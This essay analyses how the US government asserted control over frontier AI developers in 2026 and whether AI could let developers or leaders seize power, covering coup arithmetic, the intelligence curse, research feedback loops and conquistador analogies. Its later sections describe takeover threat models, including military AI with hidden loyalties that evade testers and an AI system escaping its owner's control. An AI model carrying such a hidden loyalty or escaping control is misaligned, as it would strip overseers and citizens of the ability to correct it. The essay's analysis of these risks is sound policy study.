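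Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. In the institute's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that OpenAI agreed to the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be legally correct, but a company has a strong reason to accept such a request when a competitor has just lost its best product because of a letter.

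Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether developers may also share their models with foreign governments. The secrecy matters because a hidden rule is easy to apply unequally. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who lets his own party use the newest model before an election and keeps it from the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened.

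The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, people familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). American open-weight models are exempt. The government therefore reviews these closed models before release, even though it could still withdraw them afterward, but does not review American open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The exemption makes more sense if open models stay months behind closed ones, but some open models can already help with attacks on ordinary software.

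"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description for the three developers most likely to fall under the framework, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the evidence for it is mainly two episodes in the same month, both of which ended within three weeks. Neither shows how long the government could hold back a model if its developer fought the decision in court.

### What developers can do in return

Developers have some power over the government too, partly because officials need their help. In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model at the time, and OpenAI had a similar programme. CNBC reported that the administration had begun making those choices itself by July, so developers may already be losing this power.

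A government cannot easily take over an AI developer's expertise. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, in Small Wars Journal, cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers worked at the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, whose lawyers were defending Anthropic's exclusion in court. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, Anthropic can also sell its product to other customers.

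Developers also try to write the laws that govern their models. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also not require model evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws.

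The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with only a letter and gave no detailed reasons. Under the bill's test, the government would have had to present evidence to a judge, and a bypass that exposed a few minor flaws would probably have failed. That requirement would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also delay justified ones. If Sacks was right about the cyberweapon, a dangerous model might have stayed available during the court case.

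Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic responded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A company with money and expertise can give a finished text to legislators who lack the time and staff to write their own. Legislators can still reject the text, and in this case publicity forced a revision before any vote in Congress.

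### Who could stop which use

In each of these cases, control depended mostly on where the model was running.

| Use | Could the developer stop it? | Could the US government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude already installed on military systems | No. It could object, go to court or withhold the next version | Yes, but it allowed up to six months to replace Claude |
| Public use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, within hours | Yes, by ordering Anthropic to switch them off |
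| General release of GPT-5.6 | Yes, by not releasing it | It obtained a delay by asking |
| A model that users have downloaded | No | Only by acting against the users or their chips |

Several of the government's powers remain untested. Anthropic complied with the June order and the government lifted it, so there was no ruling on whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. OpenAI accepted the request about GPT-5.6, so we don't know what the government would have done if it had refused. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon might be able to use the law to get a copy of an existing model, but making unwilling researchers train a good new one would be harder.

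Anthropic's contractual limits are untested as well. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or an official investigation. It could then have sued, but the appeals court had declined in April to suspend the exclusion, partly because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

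## Whether AI could let its developers take power

Gunmakers, physicists and software companies have all needed other people to turn an invention into power, and those people could bargain, leave or refuse. AI can do some of those people's work. If it could do nearly all of it, an AI developer would be like a hypothetical inventor whose one weapon is worth more than an army. Some researchers also expect AI to speed up AI research so much that one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. Either would be a change from the older pattern, though it is less clear that developers would gain the power.

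### People who can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Citizens supply taxes, labour, soldiers and officials, and most of them obey the law without constant coercion. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army. These people can refuse particular orders, and if the government does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

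South Korea came close to testing this on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

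Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent (0.9^20). If obedient AI replaces 17 of them, the chance that the other three all obey is about 73 per cent (0.9^3). Real commanders, however, watch one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, treats a coup as a coordination game in which officers try to join the side they expect the others to join. Obedient AI would also help a plotter in such a game, because officers who believe that a coup can succeed without them have a strong reason not to oppose it.

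This argument assumes that AI would obey the plotter. Developers could instead train a model to refuse illegal orders, and it might then be less likely to comply than a frightened officer. The risk therefore depends largely on who decides what the model refuses and how many people must agree to change those rules.

Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry about AI that obeys an official leader whatever the order, AI with a hidden loyalty to someone else, and AI that only a small group can use. The first would mainly help a president or general already in office, while the other two could help a developer. The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the check on power that reluctant soldiers provide now, for example by requiring several people to authorise important actions, letting outsiders audit the systems, and training military AI to obey the law over its operator's orders.

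### The intelligence curse

People also have power because governments and companies earn money from their work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens, so it gains less from educating them or keeping them content. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to have the same incentive, and they suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. In 2022, the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent.

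However, oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog find that some rulers built welfare states because they feared a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved over $300,000 per citizen.

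Drago and Laine reply that AI would create a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, and a state needs people to pump and guard it, while AI could replace both the workers and the guards. Better surveillance and autonomous drones could also make revolt less of a threat. This is a good reason to doubt that many autocracies would be able to follow Oman's path. It matters less in a democracy, where people can vote to tax AI companies even if nobody needs the voters' labour, as long as officials and courts still respect the vote.

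The comparison with oil does not suggest that AI developers would rule. Oil companies had the geologists and drilling equipment, but the governments of oil countries took over many of their fields. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980. An intelligence curse could lead a government to neglect its citizens without giving the company that built the AI any say in how that government rules.

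### The feedback loop in AI research

A developer would have a better chance of taking power if automated research gave it a decisive lead, one so large that the other developers together could not stop it. AI models would propose experiments, write the code and interpret the results. This work would make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner.

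Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of software progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55, gives a rough test of whether the loop would accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles research labour and speeds up progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes *d* times as much research as the one before, then:

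next doubling time = last doubling time × d / 1.46

If the first doubling takes 12 months and *d* is 1.2, the next two take about 10 and 8 months, and they keep getting shorter until something else runs out. If *d* is 1.8, the next two take about 15 and 18 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. Estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find are too uncertain to say with confidence which case is more realistic.

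When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in time gives a developer a larger advantage. If software efficiency doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its follower's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. A six-month lead could then be enough to decide a conflict, though today it is only a commercial nuisance for the follower.

The delay has to last, though, and so far followers have caught up quickly by copying. A leader could make copying harder by using its best model only for its own research, but it would give up the income from selling that model while still paying for the chips. Sales of older models could fund it for a while, but investors might ask why research spending was rising when the products were not improving. Hundreds of employees would also know about the better model, and some would get job offers from rivals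 and could take what they knew with them.

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is already speeding up AI research, but not that the loop can run without people or extra chips. METR credited AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli's correction for additional compute brought AI's share below half. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in most of the longer tasks its agents completed. We could not infer *d* even from METR's higher figure, because it measures how much AI has helped so far, while the size of a future lead depends on how much harder each further improvement becomes.

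### What a takeover would require

For a developer to take power from a government, rather than merely become rich or influential, it would probably need all of the following:

- AI much better than anything its opponents can use;
- enough compute to run that AI in large quantities;
- AI that can replace the people who would otherwise have to cooperate;
- protection from the state's police, courts and army until the takeover is complete.

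*Exclusive access.* Recent leads among released models have been brief. In Epoch AI's record of top scores, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led on 18 November 2025 with 153.1 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later with 155.1. The margins of error overlapped, so the two may have been equally good. Earlier that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro had led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it. Developers also have unreleased models, which could be further ahead. It therefore seems possible for a developer to have exclusive access to the most capable model for weeks or months. The developer would have to take power within that time unless automated research increased its lead.

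Most developers rent much of their computing power, so their suppliers could stop a takeover by cutting them off. Google is the clearest exception, because it designs its own chips and owns large data centres. It still relies on TSMC to manufacture the chips, but if TSMC refused to make more, the effect would come too late to matter in a takeover that lasted a few months. Data centres are a more immediate weakness because they are large, easy to find and dependent on the electricity grid, and a government can send people to switch them off.

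AI can write software, analyse intelligence and do a growing share of office work, but it cannot yet arrest people, guard buildings or repair power lines on the scale needed to run a country. Armies use huge numbers of drones, but people still build, transport, launch and repair them. A developer trying to take power would therefore still need many people to cooperate, and might use AI to persuade them. A British government study in 2026 found that AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers in ordinary conversation. But getting a stranger to change an opinion or make a donation is much easier than getting a police officer to obey someone with no legal authority.

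*Freedom from coercion.* The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models within hours. A developer planning a takeover would have to keep officials from noticing, make them afraid to act or get them to help. The government's dependence on a developer's models gives the developer some protection, since the Pentagon allowed itself six months to stop using Claude, but the government could still punish the company in the meantime. Getting officials to help is probably the most realistic option, but they would supply the soldiers and the legal authority, and could demand most of the power in return.

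A hidden loyalty in military AI might let a developer avoid several of these problems, because the state itself would install a system that serves the developer. The loyalty would have to go undetected by the government's testers and the developer's own staff, even while the model did useful work. A government that buys from several developers also limits what any one of them could do. These defences depend on how good the testing is, and it is difficult to prove that a complex model has no hidden loyalty.

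None of the four requirements is met today. The chance of meeting all four is hard to judge because they are related. If, for illustration, each had a one in three chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be one in 81. But a sudden acceleration in research might help a developer gain exclusive access, design better robots and learn to evade the government. The chance of meeting all four could then be much closer to one in three than to one in 81. Ruling out a takeover today is therefore weak evidence about what would follow a large jump in capability.

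### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the idea that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He cited three leaders of small groups that gained power over much larger societies: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean. He cautioned that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

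| Commander | His own force | What helped him locally | What he gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors; smallpox | The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | A civil war, an epidemic, a captive emperor and Inca generals | The Inca capital, Cuzco |
| Afonso, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Local conflicts and allies | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |

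None of them had invented the technology he used. Gunpowder came from China, and other people had long made steel swords, cannon and ocean-going ships. In this respect the men resemble Mehmed more than Orbán, so their cases are better evidence about operators than about inventors.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the conquistadors' success to strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had gained from earlier conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start with a small force.

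Historians give the allies an even larger part. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the conquest would have been impossible without them. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and provided tens of thousands of experienced fighters, food, refuge and knowledge of the country. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the historian Matthew Restall estimates that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the besieging army. In late June 1521 the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards, and tens of thousands of the allies went home. Cortés could not make them stay, but they came back in July, when the defenders were weaker.

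Restall also objects to calling the result a Spanish conquest. When the city surrendered, about a thousand Spaniards were in a country they were far from controlling, and the wars in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years.

The role of disease is more disputed. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, rejects both the claim that the 1520 epidemic was mild and the old estimate that it killed half the population. He emphasises the deaths of rulers. Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of the capital, died of smallpox after reigning for only eighty days. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of the subject towns, and Cortés won them over one by one. Chiefs even asked Cortés to appoint their successors. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that the defenders still fought hard, and that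 no epidemic helped Afonso.

Afonso is therefore the best case for Kokotajlo's view, but he too depended on local people. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (Scammell 2008, first printed in 1980) attributes European success largely to the skilful use of divisions within local societies. At Goa, Afonso took into service everyone from mercenaries to musicians, along with war elephants. J. C. Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution* (2018). He finds that military innovations mattered little before the Industrial Revolution and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. This only partly fits Afonso, who wanted strategic ports rather than whole empires but fought several empires along the way.

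These cases support Kokotajlo's narrow point that a force need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. They don't show how often such attempts succeed. In his talk he estimated that between six and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died. The cases also weaken the argument about replacing human cooperation, because the conquerors won by getting many people to cooperate with them. A developer that followed their example would need to find groups with grievances and offer them something, and these allies would have their own terms. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy under Spain for the rest of the century, although the Spaniards broke other promises once they needed their allies less.

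The conquerors also remained subject to their own state. Cortés sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba and defeated the force sent to arrest him, but then wrote long letters to the king to justify himself and claim a reward. The king soon removed him from the government of Mexico and in 1535 sent a viceroy to run it. Rivals at home had Afonso demoted. Rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541, and the Crown's forces executed his brother Gonzalo in 1548 for leading a rebellion. All of them needed the Crown's titles, reinforcements or legal recognition, and distance protected them for only a few years.

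### Other ways power could shift

A takeover by developers is only one of the possible results if AI replaces a large share of human work.

| Outcome | Who would make the important decisions | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The state commands the developers | Politicians, officials and generals | Governments decide who may use the best models |
| Owners of capital gain as a class | Shareholders, landlords and lenders | Wages fall as a share of national income |
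| Power stays divided | Several developers and governments | The lead keeps changing hands, and customers can switch |
| Human influence erodes | Nobody in particular | People approve AI decisions that they cannot check |
| An AI system escapes control | The AI system | Its owner tries to stop it and fails |

The government's interventions in 2026 make state command of AI look more likely than rule by its developers, at least in the United States. The developers would then end up in the same position as the Manhattan Project's scientists. A president with obedient AI would not need to have invented it or to own the company that made it. State command could be worse for citizens than the older pattern, because their government would control a technology that made their cooperation less necessary.

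Owners of capital could gain from AI without planning anything. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI doubles output but reduces labour's share to 20 per cent, workers receive 40 and owners 160. Output would have to triple from its original level for workers to get back to 60, and owners would then receive 240. The calculation is much the same whether the profits go to Nvidia, a cloud company or an AI developer. Many ordinary people own some shares through their pensions, which softens the effect, but most wealth belongs to a fairly small part of the population.

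*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, argues for keeping power divided. It accepts that AI improves with more computing power, so the trend is towards a few large systems, unlike the trend towards personal computers in the 1970s. Concentration could be the default, the essay concedes, but laws and institutions can still prevent it, and no party, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. The essay praises the American system of checks and balances, which did not depend on good presidents. Competition between developers is only part of such a system. It can stop one company from dominating the others, but four companies that agree on something, such as resisting a tax, may be as hard for the public to overrule as one.

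Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without anyone seizing it. A company that lets AI make its decisions outperforms one that waits for human approval, so its competitors have to do the same. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Officials then rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and advise on policy, and elections still take place but decide less and less. At first people might grow richer while losing only their *relative* influence. In the more extreme case, *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford.

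People who noticed this could try to stop it, for example by passing laws that reserve certain decisions for humans, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the laws and public opinion. That makes resistance harder, but a single country can still bind all the companies within it, as it does with safety rules. Competition between countries is a harder problem because no government can bind the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long shortage of chips or money would give institutions time to adapt.

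In all of these scenarios except the last two, AI does what its owners want. Tom Davidson, the researcher on AI self-improvement, points out that an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup would follow almost the same course. In each, someone develops AI that is better than people at most things, and the AI then takes power, either for itself or for the small group that directs it. The plotters of a coup would have reason to worry about this, because seizing power without soldiers and officials would mean handing their work to the AI, leaving few people to call on if it stopped obeying.
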